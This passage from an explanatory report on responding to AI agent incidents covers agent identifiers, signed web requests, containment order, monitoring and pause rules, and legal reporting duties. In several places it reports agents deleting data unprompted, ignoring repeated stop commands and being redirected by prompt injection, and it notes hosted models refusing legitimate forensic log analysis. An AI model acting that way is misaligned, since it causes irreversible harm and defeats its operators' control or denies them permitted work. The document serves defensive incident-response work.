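An identifier sent with the agent's action would avoid this arithmetic. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea in more detail. In that proposal, each ID belongs to one *instance*, roughly one user's session with one AI system. The ID contains a unique identifier and can link to other information, such as past incidents or the ID of the agent that created the instance. It is meant for outsiders, unlike a credential inside the deployer's own systems.

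Chan and colleagues illustrate this with scam phone calls. A user tells an agent to run the scam, and the agent creates sub-agents with several AI companies. The telephone company demands an ID from each sub-agent and stores it with the call record. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the AI companies, follow the links to the original agent and find its user. The police could trace network addresses instead, so Chan and colleagues claim only that the IDs would save time.

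For a single incident that has already ended, IDs have a considerable advantage over canaries because the victim doesn't have to predict the agent's next move and nobody has to search strangers' sessions. But the agent must have shown a genuine ID. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, invent one in another company's name, or attach somebody else's real ID to their own agent. Digital signatures can defend against much of this. If they fail, an innocent operator may get the blame, so Chan and colleagues warn against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

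A malicious operator has no reason to show an ID unless a service requires one. Governments could require IDs for large financial transactions, and services could limit how fast agents without IDs can act. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, focused on agents that move money or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services. This is a reasonable way to protect honest users, but a scammer could still operate without an ID, though more slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged in its second key update that it was too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale.

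### Signed web requests

Signed web requests are a more developed approach. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a draft standard written at Cloudflare and Google. The company behind an agent keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. Each request carries a signature, an expiry time and that address. The website receiving the request fetches the public key, checks the signature and can then log the address as the agent's identity.

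A valid signature proves that the holder of a key published at that address signed the request. According to Meunier and Major, it "says nothing about who operates the Agent", or whether the agent is harmless. They also advise against keys tied to an individual. A shop that received signed requests from OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent would therefore know to contact OpenAI, but not which customer had sent the agent. The shop could give OpenAI an exact time and page instead of asking every provider to search.

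The signing company doesn't have to be the model provider. Browserbase, for example, rents out browsers for agents to use. It should be able to connect a request from one of its browsers to a customer account without planting a canary or involving the company that runs the model.

Signatures also need careful handling as evidence. A minimal signature covers only the website's name, so anyone who copies it can reuse it on that site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours and offers ways to tie them to a particular page, but it has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. Websites must also log the signature with each request. Willison found that ChatGPT Agent identified its browser as ordinary Chrome on a Mac and put the signature in separate fields, so a site that logged only the browser name would have recorded what looked like a human visitor.

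Few agents sign their requests, though adoption is growing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven published stable browser names and network addresses that websites could check, while six used names and addresses that made them look like people. Leon Staufer, quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, said website operators could no longer tell human visitors, legitimate agents and scrapers apart.

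More companies have since begun to sign. Fingerprint's *Web Bot Auth* lists Browserbase and Manus as well as OpenAI, and says Cloudflare, AWS and Akamai support the method. Fingerprint sells tools for identifying website visitors, so it has an interest in presenting the trend as strong. Signing remains optional, and Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature doesn't show whether a visitor is an agent, a person or someone trying to hide.

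Some researchers instead try to recognise agents from their traffic. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) applied its classifier to four months of unsolicited visits and found no clear match with the agents it had studied. This was expected, because the visits came mostly from search crawlers and scanners, so the result doesn't show that the method fails. According to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), it is still unclear whether agents have traffic patterns distinct from those of people and older bots. Even a reliable fingerprint would probably identify the kind of agent, not the account behind it.

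### Privacy, cost and misuse

Canaries seem to protect ordinary users' privacy better than lasting IDs, because an operator reveals nothing until an authority investigates an incident. The provider runs the search internally, so the authority doesn't see unrelated sessions. An agent with a lasting ID would show that ID everywhere it went. Chan and colleagues compare this to the cookies that track people across websites, and worry that a government could force a company to reveal the user behind an ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

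But a canary search is a powerful surveillance tool. A government could plant an unusual phrase in an article on a banned news site, then ask providers which accounts had agents that read it. Providers who followed the protocol correctly would identify readers who had harmed nobody.

Chocron and colleagues would allow requests only from authorised parties with a legitimate basis. The provider would limit and log the requests, and review matches through its abuse or legal process before acting. These safeguards depend on who counts as an authority and whether a provider can refuse one. The provider would also keep each request secret from the operator, which stops a criminal from reacting but also prevents a wrongly matched customer from objecting before the provider acts. A hostile operator could forward a suspicious message to other people's agents so that their sessions match too.

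Canaries and signing put the work on different parties. With canaries, the authority has to prepare signals for each case, and the provider has to search every session in the window. An exact string is easy to find, while canaries of meaning need a classifier or stored activations. The effort depends on how many sessions were active at the time, not on the size of the whole log. Signing requires ongoing work from honest operators, most of whom will never be the subject of a complaint. WorkOS, which sells login software, points out that operators have to manage a key, keep its public address online and replace the key regularly.

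Signing is probably best for accidents, such as a price-checking agent that overloads a shop's website, because the operator has little reason to hide. Canaries can also help trace deliberate abuse, but only if the operator uses a hosted model and the agent reads what the authority has planted.

### Self-hosted models and empty searches

Neither approach can force a self-hosted agent to reveal its operator, and Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their protocol. Their protocol does cover open-weight models that a company hosts for customers, because that company has accounts and can keep logs.

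A self-hosted agent can identify itself if its operator wants it to. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service for issuing IDs, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours identifiers that software generates cryptographically, which are unique without a central provider. These ideas would let honest self-hosters keep using services that require an ID. But a criminal could create a new identifier for each attack, and the old ones would not lead back to them.

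An authority therefore can't rule out a hosted model when a canary search finds nothing. The agent may be self-hosted, but the search could also be empty because the provider doesn't take part, the customer has a zero-retention agreement, the agent never read the canary, or the agent's own software removed it.

Even a correctly matched account may belong to a company that sells an agent program and calls the model on behalf of its own customers. That company then has to identify the customer. Identifying the account also doesn't establish the cause. If a prompt injection redirected the agent, Chocron and colleagues still hold the operator's account responsible for the session, but regard the outside attacker as the more direct cause of the harm.

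No model provider appears to offer outsiders a canary search yet. Chocron and colleagues write that victims, platforms and providers all lack a technical way to link an agent's behaviour to its operator. The nearest thing is OpenAI's review of its own agents' activity. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that the company has notified more than 100 organisations and is searching roughly 50 petabytes of data, which it expected to take months.

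In that review, OpenAI decides what to look for and whom to tell. A victim that OpenAI hasn't contacted would need a way to request a search. Given an exact time and a unique string, the provider could search only a few minutes of logs, if the request arrived before the logs were deleted.

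## In what order to respond

After an agent has done damage, the urgent jobs are to ask the provider to keep its logs, stop the agent, disable its credentials, find out what else it touched, warn the people affected and repair the harm. These jobs conflict. Wiping the agent's machine stops it for good but destroys evidence, while copying the evidence first gives the agent, or anyone else with its credentials, more time to act.

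### Halt, revoke or preserve

The main argument for halting the agent at once is its speed. In the ops-bot case, 1.7 seconds passed between the model's request and the deletion. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, points out that an autonomous attacker doesn't pause between phases or tire of failed attempts, although most response plans assume that it will. The GTG-1002 campaign ran at several operations per second, and at that pace an agent could carry out well over a thousand more operations during a ten-minute discussion.

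A halt comes too late for a single fast deletion, which is over before anyone sees the alert. Halting matters most when the harm is continuing, and it shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. *First Hours* (2026), an unsigned AI Investigations playbook for the first four hours of an agent incident, cites an OpenClaw agent that kept deleting emails from an inbox despite repeated stop commands, until its operator killed the process on the machine.

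Others would revoke the agent's credentials first. Nakash (2026), in *The AI Agent Incident Response Runbook*, argues that containment means revoking the agent's access, not isolating a machine. A token usually works wherever someone presents it, so a child process, a scheduled job or a thief with a copy can keep using it after responders stop the agent program.

Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a discussion exercise for response teams, centres on this problem. A fictional booking company finds that its support agent, Harbor, made 214 changes to the records of 19 customers overnight. All the changes refer to one ambiguous support ticket, so they look like the work of a confused agent. An hour later, the team learns that someone used Harbor's credential from an unfamiliar address almost 90 minutes before the ticket existed, and exported guest records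 for every customer. If the team had only halted Harbor, that person would still have had access.

Revocation also has drawbacks, because it stops every other program that uses the credential and the team can no longer watch who is using it and from where. In the Harbor exercise, I think the team should still revoke it after saving the details, because the intruder could export everything again.

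The third view is that evidence and scope come first. According to *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum post, responders should preserve evidence before a preferred explanation becomes the official account. In the post's exercise, an engineer wants to blame a new model version and a colleague starts drafting a note to tell customers so, 15 minutes before the outside export is discovered.

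Stopping an agent hastily can also leave undiscovered footholds in place. The exercise includes a second credential with the same name as Harbor's, created by a former contractor's account. At OpenAI in July, responders took a compromised server offline and rebuilt it, but an agent reached the internet again within two days.

AI Investigations adds that killing an agent destroys its context window, the text the model is working from, which is "often the only record of why it acted". That overstates the risk for many coding agents, because their conversations usually survive with the provider or on disk. Killing the agent would still destroy data held only in memory, such as a decrypted secret or a script that a child process never saved. The loss could be serious if the agent program doesn't save the conversation to disk and the customer has a zero-retention agreement with the provider.

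### What published guidance recommends

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the third revision of its general guide SP 800-61, advises organisations to balance quick recovery against first observing an attacker or investigating more thoroughly. How fast they act should depend on the incident's scope, likely impact and urgency, and on the resources they have. NIST also warns that a superficial search for other affected systems can let an incident continue elsewhere indefinitely.

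Guidance written for AI agents tends to put containment first. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, places disabling tools, isolating systems and revoking leaked keys before root-cause analysis. It leaves the wider replacement of keys until recovery. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to disable an agent's tools or make them read-only, revoke its tokens and then establish the scope of the incident. It also says that containment should be reversible.

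Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) applies the same idea to automation. Its *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) recommends automated responses that are "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible". The centre also issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with US, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies in May 2026, according to the US cyber security agency, CISA (2026). The guidance recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and having agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person.

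Starting with steps that can be undone settles much of the disagreement. An engineer can disconnect a laptop, suspend a process or disable a token without knowing the cause, then reverse the step if the alert was false. These steps also destroy much less evidence than killing the agent and reinstalling the machine. AI Investigations, an anonymous playbook based on public cases, ranks its options on a similar principle. It starts with revoking access at the service, then disconnecting from the network, then suspending the process, with killing the process as a last resort. By its own account, nobody has yet tested the playbook in a real incident.

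Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026) calls containment the easy part. It argues that a competent team can revoke tokens and cut connections in minutes, but needs longer to work out what kind of incident it has and what the agent did before it stopped. That seems right for a company that has prepared, but one that doesn't know which credentials its agents hold may find containment quite hard.

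### The ops-bot deletion, minute by minute

Suppose a rule in the company's endpoint software flagged the read of the token file at 10:02, but nobody looked at the alert until 10:10, when an application failed because its storage volume was missing. The alert identifies the developer's laptop, where the agent program is still open. An incident lead and two engineers respond.

| Time | Step | Who | Reason for doing it then |
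|---|---|---|---|
| 10:10 | Write down the time and check whether the cloud service can undo the deletion | Lead | Deadlines may run from this moment, and the chance to undo may expire |
| 10:11 | Isolate the laptop from the network, except for the endpoint software's own connection | First engineer | This affects one developer and is easy to reverse |
| 10:12 | Suspend the agent program and everything it started | First engineer | Local damage stops, while the contents of memory survive |
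| 10:13 | Save the token's permissions and recent uses, then revoke it | Second engineer | A copy may exist on another machine |
| 10:15 | Copy the session and host records | First engineer | Later work on the laptop could overwrite them |
| 10:15 | Ask the model provider to preserve its logs | Lead | The provider may delete them within 30 days |
| 10:20 | Look for other uses of the token, and for scheduled jobs or new accounts | Second engineer | The deletion may be only part of the incident |
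| 10:30 | Notify the people affected | Lead | They may need to protect themselves before the cause is clear |
| 11:00 | Start restoring the data, with a new token | Both engineers | By now the team has checked for obvious footholds |

Responders isolate the laptop before revoking the token because two other engineers and a scheduled job also use ops-bot. Two people can do both steps at the same time. A single responder should normally isolate the laptop first but still revoke the token, since isolation has no effect on a token that has already left the machine.

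AI Investigations gives a command for suspending an agent on Linux or a Mac, but it freezes only one process, and its child processes keep running. The engineer has to suspend those as well, including any that have detached from it, or pause the whole virtual machine if the agent runs in one.

The first engineer then copies whatever would disappear soonest, which is the open session and, if the engineer already knows how to copy it, the contents of memory. Next, the engineer copies the conversation file, `cleanup.sh`, the agent's settings and the hook's records. The engineer takes a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy and notes the exact model and program versions, because repeating the run later requires the same model and providers can update it without notice. Nobody should ask the agent to explain itself until the copying is finished, since the question and answer would become part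 of the session.

The request for the provider to keep the records until the investigation ends should include the account, session identifier and time window. Sending it takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on any other step. If the customer has zero retention, the provider may have nothing to preserve, and the copy on the laptop becomes much more important.

While the copying continues, the second engineer searches the audit log for earlier uses of ops-bot and compares the addresses they came from with the company's. The search should cover weeks, not just the morning of the deletion. In the Harbor exercise, the export wasn't in the agent's log because Harbor hadn't made it. The team found the record only in the log of the service that received the request.

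The first notice should say what has happened and what people need to do, and leave the cause open. In the exercise, some hotels have guests arriving that day whose bookings no longer match what the guests were told. Those hotels need to check their bookings immediately, whether the cause is a bug or an intruder.

The company has to copy the evidence before it restores anything, but it can start restoring before it has a complete explanation. It can restore the backup to a new volume and give the scheduled job a new, narrower token. Hugging Face went much further after its intrusion. According to SANS, it rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean images because it couldn't tell scattered benchmark code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence.

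The company should restore the data before it turns the agent back on. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that traditional incident response assumes deterministic behaviour and patchable flaws. If the model issued the command to run the script on its own, there may be no flaw to patch, and the same agent with the same token could do it again. The company should at least remove the agent's access to the token before restarting it.

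### Facts that would change the order

If nobody knows which machine the agent is running on, the company should revoke the token first, because it has nothing else to act on. It should also revoke the token first if the token is in use at an unfamiliar address. In that case, it should quickly identify any other credentials the thief may have and revoke them at the same time as the token, because revoking only one could warn the thief to switch to another.

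If the token is used by an essential scheduled job, such as one that pays staff or runs a hospital system, the company might remove the token's power to delete volumes instead of disabling it, or give the job a new token before disabling the old one. But if the agent is still deleting data and these changes would take an hour, interrupting the job may do less harm than waiting.

People's safety comes before evidence. AI Investigations would first ask whether the agent can affect things like medical equipment or vehicles. A sudden halt could itself be dangerous in those cases, so before it deploys the agent, the company needs to have a safe way to stop the equipment.

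The playbook also suggests spending 60 seconds watching an agent that is still causing harm, if that is safe, because its behaviour is evidence. That is poor advice for a fast agent whose actions are already logged. Watching makes more sense when the company has no other record and the agent is doing something slow and minor.

If the session has ended and the token has expired, there may be nothing left to stop, and copying the records can come first. If an undo option expires in an hour, restoration comes first. If the developer is a suspect, the company should secure the laptop before asking the developer about it.

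### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

OpenAI set two time limits in its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident. Its goal is for the system to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when its reasoning monitors surface concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes of a page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

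These limits apply to OpenAI's own training runs, evaluations and internal use of coding agents, not to customers' agents. OpenAI is also building software that would terminate an evaluation if the staff it pages don't respond.

The second limit is the more important change because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. On 27 June, the alert was real, but the responders let the run continue. Under this rule, they would have needed to show that the alert was false to do so.

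Half an hour can still be too long. According to OpenAI's timeline, live production credentials appeared on the agents' message board on 11 July, 26 minutes after Hugging Face's production data was first disclosed. If notification and review each took the full 30 minutes, an hour would pass before the pause, so the rules depend on early alerts.

A customer could adopt the same default, though the right time limit depends on how much a pause disrupts. About half the alerts that Uber's analysts reviewed were false alarms, but pausing a coding session to review an alert delays a developer by only a few minutes, so the company might as well pause immediately. Pausing an agent that handles every customer's orders is a much bigger decision. A response within 30 minutes, or even 30 seconds, would have been too late to stop the ops-bot deletion. Only a check or a permission limit applied before the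 command ran could have saved the volume.

### When hosted models refuse forensic work

Responders who use a language model to read thousands of log entries need to know in advance that the model won't refuse. Hugging Face first tried frontier models through commercial interfaces, but its requests contained large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked them because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

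Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The model helped reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this work took hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company again.

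Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident. Lee agrees and doubts that a process for requesting exceptions from a provider is an adequate fallback. He discloses that he co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident that reaches the same conclusion.

The advice is sound for a company that might have to investigate an intrusion. It is less urgent for a case like ops-bot, where the logs contain ordinary commands that a hosted model would probably agree to analyse. A small company may lack the hardware to run a large model, so it could arrange in advance for a forensic firm to supply one. Model providers have an advantage, since Anthropic was able to use Claude to analyse the GTG-1002 attacks.

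A model that accepts the work may still get it wrong. SANS describes Hugging Face's logs as full of agents' monologues and benchmark code that resembled rootkits. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* reports a 2026 survey by Splunk, which sells monitoring software, of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries. Of those surveyed, 62 per cent frequently relied on AI agents to work out why systems had failed, but more than half had no way to measure whether the agents were right.

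Investigators who use a model to analyse the logs should check its important conclusions against the raw records. They should give the model only copies of the logs, and no network access or working credentials, because the logs may contain the prompt injection that redirected the first agent.

### Who decides

In the same survey, 38 per cent of respondents said their organisation hadn't decided who is responsible for a misbehaving agent. The candidates were the data science team that built the model, the team that runs the infrastructure and the security team. Help Net Security gives the example of an agent stuck in a loop that calls an internal service thousands of times a minute. Engineers see this as a performance fault and security staff as something like an attack, so each team could reasonably wait for the other.

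The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that an incident commander be accountable for declaring the incident and taking a model offline, while an AI engineer carries out the shutdown. Legal staff would be accountable for external communications, and the commander would consult them before taking a model offline. That consultation is sensible for a public service but could waste time if it were required for a single laptop at night.

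A better rule would let the engineer on call take reversible steps without asking anyone. NIST says an incident policy should specify which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and that leaders may need to decide on high-impact actions such as shutting down critical services. In the Harbor exercise, the team first asks whether to stop the agent and who can accept the effect on customers. A company can answer both questions for each agent before deploying it, when nobody is under pressure.

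Someone also needs to be responsible for deciding when to restart. In July, OpenAI resumed its tests too early, and it now plans a protocol that will specify who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve restoration.

NIST also recommends giving outsiders a way to report possible incidents. In the exercise, the first warning is an email from a hotel, seven hours after the export. An outsider who has traced an agent to its operator still needs an address to write to and someone at the company who will take the message seriously.

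### Contracts between deployer and provider

A deployer can't require a model provider to save logs or explain an alert unless a contract or a law gives it that right. NIST advises organisations to set out in their contracts with service providers how they will share information and coordinate, and who has the authority to act. For agents, that means agreeing on whom to contact in an emergency, how quickly the provider must act on a preservation request, how long it will keep the records and how the deployer will receive them.

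The contract should also cover how the provider responds to suspected misuse. Suspending the whole account could stop every agent the customer runs, so the customer might prefer the provider to block a single key and call a named person. NIST suggests setting limits on such decisions and on the provider sharing sanitised details of the incident with other customers.

Other contracts have their own deadlines, and AI Investigations advises responders to check the notice clauses in their insurance policies and customer agreements. The incident lead needs these terms at hand because the first notice may be due long before the investigation is complete.

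### Legal duties to keep logs and report

The main AI laws place most of their incident duties on the companies that build models or high-risk systems. An ordinary customer whose coding agent deletes a storage volume may have no duty to report it under these laws.

| Law | Who it covers | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Log the system's operation and keep the logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I |
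| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

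Under the EU's AI Act, a provider could have to report an incident before it has any duty to keep the logs needed to explain it. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that the reporting duty in Article 73 applies from August 2026, while the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, defers the requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include the logging duties. The "provider" under the Act is whoever puts the AI system on the market under its own name, which may be the maker of the agent program and not the company that runs the model.

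Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the office also receives the Article 73 reports when the same company provides both the model and the system built on it.

According to AI Investigations, Article 73 shortens the reporting deadline to ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete first report, so it can report on time and still investigate properly.

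Article 73 also affects when repairs can start. AI Investigations tells responders not to patch, update or clean up the system, on the grounds that the article prohibits changes that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This advice is stricter than the law, which bars a provider from making such changes during its investigation only until it has informed the authorities. Companies outside the Act's scope can copy the system's state and then begin repairs.

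SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover companies that develop frontier models, not customers who only run agents on them. Customers are more likely to have duties under data protection law. If the deleted volume contained personal data covered by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, accidentally losing that data could count as a breach that the company must report to a regulator within 72 hours. The lead in the ops-bot case therefore needs to find out that same morning what was on the volume, even if nobody yet knows why the agent ran the script.
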